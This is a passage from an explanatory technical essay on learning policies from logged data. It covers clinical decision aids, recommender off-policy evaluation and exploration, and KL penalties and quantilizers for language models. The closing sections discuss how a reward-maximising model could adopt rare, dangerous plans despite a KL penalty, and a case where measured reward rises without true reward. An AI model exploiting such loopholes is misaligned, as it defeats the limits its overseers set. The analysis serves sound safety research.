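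That result comes from only about 70 judgements for each type of display, and the interval around the 27% runs from 12% to 43%, so a moderate benefit is possible. The images were also hard: physicians without AI got 24% of them right. The examples were typical cases of the suggested diagnosis, whereas AOC's would be the closest matches to the patient. Like AOC's precedents, however, they illustrated only the AI's own answer.

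Other experiments have had conflicting results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) warns that good examples can be deceptive, citing work by Morrison and colleagues in which correct examples misled experts into accepting wrong advice. But in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples helped people more than lists of important features did, partly because they revealed when a prediction was unreliable. A poor match between the examples and the case could alert people to an unreliable prediction, but examples that match well would hide the problem when the prediction is wrong.

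*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when an explanation makes the answers easier to check. A radiologist can compare four images in seconds, but comparing several intensive-care charts would take much longer.

Expertise and timing also matter. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin-disease diagnosis that compared different forms of AI assistance, including similar images, heat maps, written explanations and a prediction alone. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and wrong advice seldom misled them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that they deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to commit to a decision before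 showing them the AI's recommendation and its precedents.

A more promising approach is to show how the AI itself performed on similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its record on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Such a record is easy to compile for diagnoses that doctors later confirm. A treatment policy learned from old charts has no such record, because when it disagrees with the doctors, nobody knows how the patient would have done on its advice.

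## Recommenders trained on logs: forbidding unsupported items or reporting support

Online shops and video sites have the same gap in their records as hospitals, because nobody knows whether a visitor would have clicked on an item the system never showed. But a poor film suggestion does little harm, so a site can often fill the gap by showing the item. Recommender researchers have therefore looked at alternatives to forbidding poorly recorded choices, such as reporting how heavily a new policy depends on them.

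### One visit, one choice

In the simplest version of the problem, a visitor arrives, the system shows one item and the visitor responds. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, treat this as a contextual bandit, a single-step decision problem. The context is the system's data about the visitor, the action is the item it shows, and the reward might be a click or a purchase. Each visit has one importance weight, so the weights don't multiply as they do over a stay in intensive care.

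Because the catalogue is so large, the logging policy (the term for the behaviour policy in work on recommenders) may give most items no chance of appearing to a particular visitor. Importance weighting then fails however much data there is, because it adds up the weighted rewards of only the items that visitors saw. It therefore treats an item nobody saw as if it had earned a reward of zero.

Treating unseen items as earning zero reward can be cautious or reckless, depending on the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible result, so a learning algorithm will avoid unseen items. Subtracting 1 from every logged reward makes zero the best result, so the algorithm will favour them. When Sachdeva and colleagues made this change in one experiment, ordinary importance weighting did much worse, although the problem was otherwise the same.

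### Measuring the blind spot

Sachdeva and colleagues define support divergence as the share of a new policy's choices that the logging policy could never have made:

D(π | π₀) = average over contexts x of [ Σ π(y | x) over all items y with π₀(y | x) = 0 ]

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the logging policy. Suppose the logging policy shows a visitor film A 70% of the time, film B 30% of the time and film C never. A new policy that shows A 20%, B 20% and C 60% of the time has a support divergence of 0.6 for this visitor.

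Their Theorem 1 shows that, even with unlimited data, importance weighting can select a policy that falls short of the best one by the full range of rewards times the largest support divergence among the candidates. They illustrate this with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy that earns −0.1 on average and a bad one that earns −0.7. Suppose the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6 and every unseen item it picks would earn −1. Those items account for −0.6 of its −0.7, but because they aren't in the log, the algorithm estimates its reward as −0.1 and can't tell it from the good policy.

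Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Forbidding** unsupported items sets their probability to zero and scales up the rest. The visitor in the example would get A and B half the time each. This is a support restriction with the lowest possible threshold, since any chance above zero is enough.
- **Filling in** rewards gives each unsupported item an assumed reward. This can be the worst possible value or the prediction of a model trained on the log.
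- **Capping** limits the policy's support divergence to a chosen maximum. With a cap of 0.1, the system could still show film C to some visitors, as long as unsupported choices made up no more than a tenth of its recommendations.

To apply the cap, an auditor can estimate how much a policy relies on unseen items without a list of those items, because the average importance weight and the support divergence add up to 1. In the film example, the weights are 0.2/0.7 for A and 0.2/0.3 for B. Weighted by how often the old system showed each film, they average 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 is the probability the new policy gives film C. The log only has to include the old policy's probability for each item it showed.

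Estimating the support divergence can take a lot of data. By a bound that Sachdeva and colleagues prove, about 7.4 million records are enough to be 95% sure of it to within five percentage points if the rarest item on display had a 1% chance of appearing. If that chance was one in 10,000, the number rises to 74 billion. Because this is a worst-case bound, far fewer records would often be enough.

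### When forbidding removes the right answer

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on logs they made from two datasets, neither of which came from a live recommender. One, CIFAR-10, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A deliberately undertrained image classifier served as the logging policy. It chose one label per photograph, and the log recorded only whether that label was right. The other dataset describes each credit-card transaction by 28 numbers. They used 20 as the context and eight as the rewards for eight possible actions. To create blind spots, they made the logging policies more and more deterministic and set every probability below 1% to zero.

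Forbidding unsupported actions performed substantially worse than the other remedies and gained least from additional data. Sachdeva and colleagues conjecture that the rule often removed the best action. Bias from missing support can't explain the result, because a policy that makes no unsupported choices doesn't have that bias. In the hardest photograph test, 81% of the labels had no support, which left about two labels per picture on average. If the right label isn't one of them, the policy can't get that picture right however much data it has. The rule clearly reduced capability, but the results appear only as curves, so it is hard to say exactly by how much.

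Capping did well on both datasets. On the photographs, its accuracy was 88.4% when 43% of labels had no support and 84.7% when 81% had none, compared with 57.4% for the original logging policy. (The caption calls these error rates, but a selection method that knew the right answers scored highest, so they must be accuracies.) A method that combines a reward model with importance weights did about as well until the researchers gave the reward model fewer features. The method's accuracy then dropped, while capping, which uses no reward model, was unaffected.

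These tests probably make forbidding look worse than it would in some real systems. The classifier may never have tried the label "truck" on one photograph, but it tried that label on others, so a network could still learn what trucks look like. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes such cases from new actions, which appear nowhere in the log. With new items, the other remedies have less to learn from, so their advantage over forbidding may be smaller. The tests also had at most ten actions. For very large catalogues, *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* (2020) proposes estimating value from a small set of relevant actions and ignoring the rest, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

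### Keeping every old policy running

Under a ban on unsupported items, a reviewer can audit any recommendation by checking whether the old system could have made it. The check is simple to state, but it requires running the old system on that visitor. The recommender also has to run the old system for every recommendation, to determine which items are eligible.

The burden grows each time the site retrains. The log then contains data from several policies, and an item is eligible if any of them could have shown it. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the system would have to evaluate every earlier policy at each decision. After a year of weekly retraining, the site would have 52 old models to run, and a reviewer would need working copies of all 52, along with the inputs each one takes. By comparison, checking why a dose was eligible under DPRL requires only the stored records.

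The cap needs only the probabilities already in the log. Because it applies to the policy as a whole, a reviewer can confirm that at most 10% of recommendations are unsupported but can't tell which ones.

### CASP: a penalty and a report

Large recommenders usually work in two stages. A candidate generator reduces the catalogue to a short list, and a ranker chooses from that list. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, note that a new generator can give the ranker items that never appeared in the log. Any estimate based on importance weights is then biased unless further assumptions hold. One of their methods evaluates the ranker only on items that both the old and new generators offer, although the live system could still show the others. Another method uses familiar items as stand-ins for similar new ones. Both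 work best if the new items perform much like the old ones.

Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, proposes a way to choose from a fixed list of generator-ranker combinations. It scores each combination as a whole, because a generator that looks good by itself may leave out the items that the ranker would have used best. In a small constructed example, choosing the generator separately led to a value of 0.21, when 0.85 was possible. The score is

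estimated value − λ · support burden

where λ sets how much caution to apply. The support burden is

B(π) = average over contexts x of [ Σ π(g, y | x)² / μ(g, y | x) ]

The sum is over every generator g and every item y that g can offer. Here π(g, y | x) is the probability, given x, that the new policy uses g and shows y, and μ(g, y | x) is the same probability for the logging policy.

Suppose there is one generator with two items, and the old system showed item A 90% of the time and item B 10% of the time:

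| New policy | Calculation | Support burden |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as before | 0.81/0.9 + 0.01/0.1 | 1 |
| Always A | 1/0.9 | 1.1 |
| Half A, half B | 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 | 2.8 |
| Always B | 1/0.1 | 10 |

When the log covers everything a policy would do, the number of records divided by the burden is roughly the effective sample size. A log of 10,000 visits has an effective sample size of about 1,000 for the policy that always shows B, which is also the number of visits in which B appeared.

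The penalty does not depend on the length of the log. At λ = 0.05, the setting in Chapagain's main experiments, item B would have to beat item A by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the formula ranked it higher. This margin is the same whether B appeared 1,000 times or a million, although 1,000 appearances are enough to estimate its click rate to within about three percentage points. A threshold on counts would allow B in both cases. Chapagain found the penalty too harsh in this form and rescaled it for the main experiments.

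Along with the chosen policy, CASP returns a support report short enough to read in a minute. It lists the estimated value, the support burden, the effective sample size, the largest importance weight and the share of choices outside the log's support. It also shows how the use of each generator would change.

### A bound on the price of caution

Chapagain proves that the value lost by choosing cautiously is limited:

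value of the best policy − value of the chosen policy ≤ λ · B(best policy)

The chosen policy has the highest score after the penalty, so any value it loses relative to the best policy must be offset by a lower penalty, and that reduction can't be larger than the best policy's whole penalty. The formula assumes that value and burden are known exactly, but a second version adds terms for estimation error. If every generator and every item within it had at least a 5% chance of selection, and there were 50 combinations to choose from, bringing those terms below 0.1 would take nearly 300 million records.

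Even with exact values, the bound is useful only if the best policy is already close to the old one. At λ = 0.05, the permitted loss is larger than the entire range of rewards if the best policy's burden is above 20. The best policy's average burden was between 28 and 73 in three of Chapagain's four main sets of simulations, and 15 in the other. The bound also doesn't apply directly to those simulations, because they use a rescaled penalty.

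The measured loss of value in the simulations was much smaller. On average, CASP's policies had a true value of 0.715 and a burden of 26.8. Choosing by estimated value alone gave a true value of 0.718 and a burden of 31.3, and the strongest competitor, based on earlier work by Ma and colleagues, gave 0.722 and 38.7. The best available policies averaged a true value of 0.830, so poor estimates reduced every method's value far more than caution reduced CASP's.

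### A well-supported policy that may still be worse

The other test used MovieLens 1M, a collection of about a million film ratings. It records what people rated but not what a website showed them, so Chapagain had to construct an artificial logging system with four generators. They offered popular films, films in a user's favourite genres, films that similar users liked, and obscure films. A recommendation counted as a success if the user rated the film 4 or higher. These are the averages over 20 runs:

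| | Chosen by estimated value alone | Chosen by CASP |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Support burden | 658 million | 39.6 |
| Choices outside the log's support | 66% | under 0.1% |
| Effective sample size | 352 | 213 |
| Largest importance weight | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Use of the "similar users" generator | 92% | 31% |

The burden of 658 million is less dramatic than it looks, because the software replaces probabilities of zero with one in a billion to avoid dividing by zero. A policy that makes 66% of its choices where the log has no support therefore gets a burden of about 660 million. The 66% figure gives the same information more clearly.

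The effective sample size, by contrast, makes the unsupported policy look like the safer one. It uses only the weights of recorded choices, so it can miss unsupported ones completely. If a policy picks unseen films 66% of the time and otherwise copies the old system, every record gets the same weight, 0.34, and equal weights give a perfect effective sample size. The average weight reveals the problem, because it is 0.34 when it should be close to 1. A reviewer should check both numbers. The published effective sample sizes also need some caution. The figure for random recommendations is 31,475, apparently from 5,000 records, but the usual formula can't give a result larger than the number of records.

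CASP avoided the unsupported policy, but its own choice may not have been a good one. Because the logging system was artificial, Chapagain could also reconstruct each policy's true value. CASP's choices averaged 0.453, and choices based on estimated value alone averaged 0.442. The old system scored 0.474 and random recommendations 0.494. The best policy scored 0.543, though it had the lowest estimated value in the comparison. If the reconstruction is right, a team that followed CASP would have replaced its recommender with a slightly worse one because of an estimated value of 0.831 and a favorable support report.

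How the penalty was scaled also made a large difference. The original, harsher version produced policies with a value of 0.519 on MovieLens, well above the old system's, but it did worse than the rescaled version in most of the simulations.

### Forbid it or disclose it

Banning unsupported items assures a reviewer that every recommendation has support in the logs, but it also excludes any good item that the old system didn't recommend. Reporting support leaves the decision to people, who might accept a policy that makes 5% of its choices without support and reject one that makes 66% of them that way.

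On MovieLens, the penalty worked almost like a ban. Settings of λ from 0.01 to 0.1 all gave the same average value and burden, and only λ = 0 allowed the unsupported policies. Chapagain describes this as a threshold rather than a gradual trade-off. The report was more informative than the penalty because it traced the problem to the "similar users" generator. That generator had no support in 69% of the contexts, yet the policy chosen by estimated value used it in 92%. A team that knew this could let the old system use that generator more often for a few weeks and then repeat the evaluation.

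In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) build such trials into the algorithm. They argue that a search restricted to actions close to the supported ones may find only inferior policies. Their algorithm relies on the log for actions with plenty of data and tries the others on live users. In a simulation for *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) found that without some trials, a cautious system may hardly ever show new items. Disclosure therefore suits film recommendations better than sepsis care, where such trials are rarely possible.

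The support report is short and helps readers check the policy's claimed value. However, it doesn't show which items the policy recommends to which users, and readers can't trace its totals back to individual records. It is also only as accurate as the logged probabilities, which Chapagain had to reconstruct for MovieLens. Chapagain did not test whether engineers made better decisions after seeing the report.

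### Who publishes one?

A limited search found no deployed recommender that publishes a support report, but it didn't cover EU audit reports or the platforms' own disclosures. The OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* says the relevant methods for studying a recommender's effects are available only inside companies. It proposes that companies use these methods to answer questions of public interest, starting with the spread of terrorist and violent extremist content.

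Some companies have released data that outsiders could use to work out part of a support report. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) accompanies recommendation logs from the online shop ZOZOTOWN and shows how often each item appeared. KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video platform, is especially useful because it shows how people respond to videos the recommender would not have chosen. The platform sometimes replaced a recommended video with one picked at random from a pool of 7,583.

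Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand to compare random and normal recommendations for the same 12,472 users over 17 days. Of the 7,274 videos that these users saw through random replacement, 1,788, or about a quarter, never appeared in their normal recommendations. These missing videos accounted for only about 4% of the squared difference between the normal and random averages for whole categories of video. A drawback of random trials is that users watch less of what they are shown. Among videos that appeared both ways, users watched an average of 34% of a video when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was a random replacement.

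## Recommenders that stay with the familiar: popular items and new items

A recommender partly creates the records it later learns from. The more often it shows an item, the more data it has on that item, and the safer the item looks to a cautious system. Researchers call this the Matthew effect (the rich get richer). An item with few or no records can stay hidden even if it is good.

Ordinary recommenders can concentrate choices on a few items even without a rule restricting them to well-evidenced options. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening with eight common algorithms, retraining each one monthly. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are chosen equally often and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all choices. On Amazon data, one algorithm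 raised the coefficient from 0.71 when shoppers ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. The changes in music were much smaller. Individual users' choices also narrowed over time however often they followed recommendations, even if they never did, so the simulated users' own habits must explain part of the narrowing.

### How caution favours popular categories

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, looked at what caution adds. They began with MOPO, a method that learns a model of users from the logs and trains a recommender on it. MOPO forbids nothing, but it marks down items whose appeal the model can't predict well:

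adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.6 for a comedy clip and 0.7 for a pottery clip. The uncertainty is 0.1 for comedy and 0.4 for pottery, because few people have seen pottery clips. Without the penalty, the recommender picks pottery. With λ at 0.5, comedy scores 0.55 and pottery 0.50, so the recommender picks comedy and learns nothing more about pottery.

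Gao and colleagues tested this on simulated users built from KuaiRand, with its randomly inserted videos, and KuaiRec, another set of video data. In KuaiRec, 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so their true response to almost any recommendation is known. The researchers measured how many recommendations came from the dominant categories, the most popular ones that together cover 80% of the training items.

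Adding the penalty on KuaiRec raised that share from 36% to 48%. It also raised the average reward per recommendation from 0.77 to 0.89, so the cautious system was better at choosing individual videos. But sessions became shorter, and the total reward per session stayed about the same.

### Do people leave when recommendations repeat?

Gao and colleagues also examined real logs from 27,285 video users and 120,322 music listeners. They calculated each user's daily repeat rate by dividing the number of views by the number of different categories viewed. Someone who watches 20 videos from three categories has a repeat rate of 6.67. For music, they used artists instead of categories. In nearly every group of similarly active users, those with higher repeat rates were less likely to return the next day.

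This association doesn't show that repetition caused people to leave. Someone who is already losing interest may watch only a few familiar categories before giving up, and people with narrow tastes may visit less often anyway. Comparing users with similar numbers of daily views controls only for activity. The music logs also record what people played, which they may have chosen without a recommender.

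A randomised experiment gives better evidence that variety helps. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, changed how YouTube filled a page. Their method estimates a user's possible purposes, such as learning something or finding a new creator, and gives each one less weight once a video on the page serves it. Daily active users and their overall enjoyment both increased. The experiment tested one way of adding variety and did not test a penalty on uncertainty.

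### DORL: a bonus for varied histories

Gao and colleagues' repair, DORL, keeps the uncertainty penalty and adds a term for how varied past recommendations were in the user's current situation:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ₁ · uncertainty + λ₂ · (entropy − log of the number of items)

Entropy measures variety. With four items, the term in brackets is 0 if the old system showed all four equally often and −1.39 if it always showed the same one. DORL estimates the term by finding every place in the logs where the user's last few items appeared together and counting what came next. The term is the same whichever item the recommender picks now, so it works indirectly, by rewarding choices that lead to situations where past recommendations were varied.

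The estimate can be misleading when data are scarce. If a combination of items occurs only once in the logs, only one item can follow it, so the history looks completely uniform. DORL may then treat the history as lacking variety simply because there is little data on it.

These are the average results on the simulated users, with sessions limited to 30 recommendations:

| Method | KuaiRec: total reward | KuaiRec: session length | KuaiRec: dominant categories | KuaiRand: total reward | KuaiRand: session length | KuaiRand: dominant categories |
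|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User model, no penalty | 12.0 | 15.6 | 36% | 10.9 | 25.3 | 31% |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 12.8 | 48% | 10.9 | 25.0 | 34% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 26.7 | 38% | 11.9 | 27.6 | 30% |
| BCQ | 2.1 | 3.0 | 67% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.5 | 3.2 | 39% | 2.0 | 9.0 | 78% |

DORL's advantage on KuaiRec came entirely from longer sessions, since its reward per recommendation was lower than MOPO's. The simulation strongly favours DORL on session length, because a simulated user quits as soon as a category recurs within a few recommendations. A system that rotated through all the categories would draw about 39% of its recommendations from the dominant categories on KuaiRec and 28% on KuaiRand, very close to DORL's figures. When Gao and colleagues made the users more tolerant of repetition, other methods with a user model did better than DORL.

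BCQ and conservative Q-learning did very badly, but their caution may not be the main reason. Both learn directly from sparse logs, where the quitting rule is hard to detect, while the other three methods can train on the user model any number of times.

Later work suggests that better predictions matter more than further variety. *DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) kept DORL's variety term but repeatedly corrected the predicted rewards using similar users. The total reward on KuaiRec rose to 35.2, although sessions were hardly longer than DORL's. The share of recommendations from dominant categories also rose, to 49%. A recommender trained on the true rewards reached 36.7 with a share of 56%, so some of the concentration that DORL removed reflected what people liked. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that popularity can spread good items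 to more people, but that it is hard to tell whether popularity comes from quality or from the system.

### New items get no credit

A new item has no records. Forbidding such items did poorly in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, but Kiyohara and colleagues found that a rule about overall performance can exclude them almost as effectively. Their method, Safe OPG, accepts a new policy only if its value exceeds a threshold C with high probability. They set C to 95% of the old system's average reward in their experiments.

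To check this, Safe OPG splits the logs in two. It trains on one half and uses the other to calculate a cautious lower limit on the policy's value:

average of z − √(2 ln(2/δ) · variance of z / (n − 1)) − 7 z_max ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here z is a recorded reward multiplied by its capped importance weight, z_max is the largest possible z, n is the number of records, and δ is the accepted chance of error. If the limit falls below C, training puts more weight on imitating the recorded choices that earned rewards.

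New items add nothing to this limit because they have no recorded rewards. Suppose a policy shows new items 10% of the time and otherwise copies the old system. Every importance weight is then 0.9, so the estimate is 90% of the old value and the policy fails, even if people love the new items. To pass, it would have to do at least 5.6% better than the old system on its other recommendations. With 250,000 records and a success rate of about 25%, statistical uncertainty lowers the limit for such a policy by only about 1%, at 95% confidence.

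Kiyohara and colleagues tested Safe OPG on simulated users based on MovieLens, with 800 old films and 200 new ones. They did 30 runs with each of seven old systems of varying quality. Safe OPG met the safety condition in all 210 runs. A method that didn't enforce the condition violated it in 83 runs, and one based on conservative Q-learning violated it in 47.

This made Safe OPG perform worse than the method without the condition when the old system was bad. With the worst old system, Safe OPG raised the average reward by 4% and the other method raised it by 42%. With the best one, the average reward fell by 2% under Safe OPG and by 19% under the other method. Kiyohara and colleagues conclude that Safe OPG hardly ever shows new films. That holds for six of the seven old systems, where new films made up more than a tenth of recommendations in just two of 180 runs. With the seventh, they made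 up more than a tenth in 28 of 30 runs.

### Relaxing the rule in stages

Their remedy, DEPSUE, releases several versions in turn and lets later ones use the safety margin that earlier ones have built up. Version k must satisfy

lower limit for version k + measured average rewards of versions 1 to k − 1 > k · C

Suppose the old system earns 100 and C is 95. If the first version earns 103, it exceeds C by 8, so the second version's lower limit can be as low as 87. A version that otherwise copied the old system could then give new items up to 13% of its recommendations, instead of 5%.

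The condition applies to the average over all versions so far, so one version can fall below the threshold if earlier ones did well. That is reasonable for film recommendations, but the people who use the weaker version get worse suggestions.

In a second test, Kiyohara and colleagues recommended labels for documents, with 8,000 old labels and 2,000 new ones. They compared DEPSUE with a plain rule that follows the old system 95% of the time and picks a new label at random otherwise. Each cell shows the average reward, with the old system's set at 1, and the share of recommendations that were new:

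| Method | Poor old system | Medium old system | Near-optimal old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version (Safe OPG) | 1.09, 9.1% new | 1.10, 3.2% new | 1.04, 1.1% new |
| Five versions (DEPSUE) | 1.03, 10.8% new | 1.01, 6.7% new | 0.97, 2.4% new |
| Random 5% | 0.99, 5.0% new | 0.98, 5.0% new | 0.98, 5.0% new |

Staged relaxation showed more new labels in every case, but it lost most or all of the improvement over the old system. With the near-optimal old system, the plain rule was better on both measures. It also never broke the safety condition, while DEPSUE with five versions broke it in two of 30 runs. DEPSUE's advantage is that it explores more when the old system is poor, and nobody has to know beforehand how good that system is.

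### Locked out for three rounds

A support threshold can keep out a better item indefinitely. Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits a week from a certain kind of visitor. Video A has a click rate of 10%, with plenty of records. Video B would have a click rate of 15%, but the site has shown it only ten times. The site requires 100 records before a video is eligible, and it retrains weekly.

Under the threshold alone, A gets every visit and B stays at ten records. With a small exploration budget, the site also shows B to a random 5% of visitors until B is eligible:

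| Week | Records on B, threshold only | Expected clicks | Records on B, with exploration | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 102.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | | 300 | | 355 |

Records are counted at the start of each week. By the third week, B has 110 records and the site can switch to it. There is still about a 7% chance that B looks worse than A by bad luck and the site stays with A. If B's true click rate were 5%, the site would lose five clicks in total over the two weeks of exploration, so it risks five clicks for a likely gain of 50 a week.

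In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) describe a classic version of this trap that occurs without a threshold. A system tries two options once each, the better one happens to fail and the worse one succeeds, and the system never tries the better one again. They prove that such failures are typical even when each user makes several choices and experiments a little. That trap requires bad luck, but the threshold excludes B even if all ten of its viewers clicked. Without the threshold, B would have about a 46% chance of getting at least two clicks from its ten viewers and so looking better than A from the start.

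Exploration isn't always worthwhile. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) notes that exploring gives up some reward throughout, whereas a system that only exploits what it knows loses heavily only if it settles on a worse option. If the site were closing in two weeks and B was worse, exploring would only lose clicks. In hospitals, the lock-out is less complete as long as the agent only advises, because doctors continue to try other treatments, but it would become more complete if they began to follow the agent closely.

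### Exploration on a live platform

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a similar budget on a short-video platform with billions of users. They reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to these slots and had to compete normally.

Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own part of the catalogue. Otherwise, videos discovered by one group would have become available to the other, and the experiment would have missed the main benefit. After three months, the group with reserved slots had about 50% more videos that went on to succeed without help. This held for videos with 10,000 later positive responses and for those with 10 million. Some of the increase may have come from creators, who produced more successful videos when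 new work had a better chance.

The evidence that viewers benefited is less direct. When Su and colleagues removed random parts of the catalogue, the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. They infer that a larger stock of discoverable videos would raise that number, which is plausible, but their experiment only removed videos. The short-term loss seems modest, since *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) found that reserving a slot for new content had only a minor effect on immediate engagement.

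### Predictable, but not explained

Repetitive recommendations are easier to predict. On KuaiRand, nearly every recommendation from BCQ came from 13 of the 46 categories. But a reviewer who knows this still can't tell which video a given user will see, or why. The policy is a neural network, and narrowing its output doesn't simplify it. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Kiyohara and colleagues tested whether people could predict the recommendations or find errors in them.

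Tracing a recommendation to its records can also falsely reassure an auditor. In one of Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, coffee purchases were 36% higher when users followed recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. An auditor would find many purchases that support recommending coffee, but the recommender helped produce them, and they can't show whether shoppers would have preferred something they never saw.

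Safe OPG helps an auditor more because its safety condition is a single inequality that anyone with the held-back records can recalculate. The condition covers only the average over all users, so a policy could pass while serving a small group badly. Simply estimating the value of a finished policy was much less reliable in Kiyohara and colleagues' tests. When they used a learned reward model for the estimates, every policy that was worse than the old system passed. With importance weighting, 10% of the bad policies from one training method and 32% from another passed, while 78% and 42% of the good ones failed.

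Exploration makes individual recommendations less predictable, but it can make the system as a whole easier to check. In the two-video example, a reviewer can confirm from the logs that B received about 5% of visits, then compare its click rate with A's. With the threshold alone, the logs would contain three weeks of consistent behaviour and almost no evidence about whether A was the right choice.

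## Language models held close to human text

A video site can count how often it showed an item to a certain kind of visitor. Developers of a language model can't do the same, because the model's "state" is all the text so far, and almost no long text occurs twice. Even with only 1,000 plausible words at each point, there are 10⁶⁰ possible passages of 20 words, so a threshold on counts would forbid nearly everything. Developers instead use a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. It has learned to predict human text and can give a probability for any passage, including one that nobody has ever written. This makes the method workable, but the probability doesn't come with a list of cases to check, whereas a treatment that passes a threshold of 20 has at least 20 patient charts behind it.

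### A price on unusual text

During reinforcement learning, each text x earns a reward r(x), such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem. To keep the model near the reference, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

average r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the texts that π writes. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two models are identical. This is a closeness constraint, and its best policy has a simple form:

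π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The quantity to maximise turns out to equal β ln Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*, so it is highest when the two are the same. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference as a prior belief about text and the reward as evidence that updates it.

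The ward example shows what β does. Suppose the doctors' habits are the reference and estimated survival is the reward:

| Treatment | Reference | Estimated survival | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 61% | 8% |
| B | 25% | 72% | 27% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 80% | 12% | 84% |

With the weaker penalty, most patients get treatment C based on five cases. An action with zero reference probability would stay at zero, but language models give nearly every text some probability, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for almost any text.

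The penalty helps keep text readable. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a model trained to avoid text that a classifier rated as toxic. Without a penalty, the model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", partly because of a quirk in the classifier. With one, it wrote varied phrases such as "world leader" and "college professor". It is less clear that the penalty gives developers more of what they want. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a penalty may raise the measured reward without raising the true one, compared with stopping training early at the same distance from the reference model.

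### One in a million for 13.8 nats

Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of conversations. A policy that always shows it, and otherwise copies the reference, makes each of those conversations 1/p times as likely. Its divergence is therefore ln(1/p):

| How often the reference shows the behaviour | Cost of always showing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats |
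| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats |

This penalty applies once to the whole conversation. Spread over 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 13.8 nats is 0.014 per token, which looks like almost no change. With β at 0.01, the one-in-a-million behaviour is worth adopting if it raises the average reward by more than 0.14. The penalty depends only on rarity, so it is the same for a harmless quirk and an equally rare but dangerous plan.

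Applying a filter like BCQ's to each token would not close this loophole. Twenty tokens that each have a 50% probability under the reference would all pass, yet the sequence they form has a probability of about one in a million. A threshold on the probability of whole passages would reject ordinary text, since even a passage of 1,000 tokens that each have a 50% probability has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

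### Quantilizers: a cap on every action

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a stricter rule called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution D, such as the actions people would take and how often they would take them. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random in the original proportions:

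Q(a) = D(a) / q for actions in the top fraction, otherwise 0

An action on the borderline gets the remaining probability. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as under D, so if harm is never negative, expected harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. If one in 10,000 human plans would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most 1% of the time, even if all the disastrous plans ranked near the top. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

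A limit on KL divergence protects much less well than this quantilizer at the same distance from human behaviour, which is ln(100), or 4.6 nats. Another policy at that distance could differ from human behaviour only by choosing the disastrous plans more often, and it would then cause a disaster 57% of the time.

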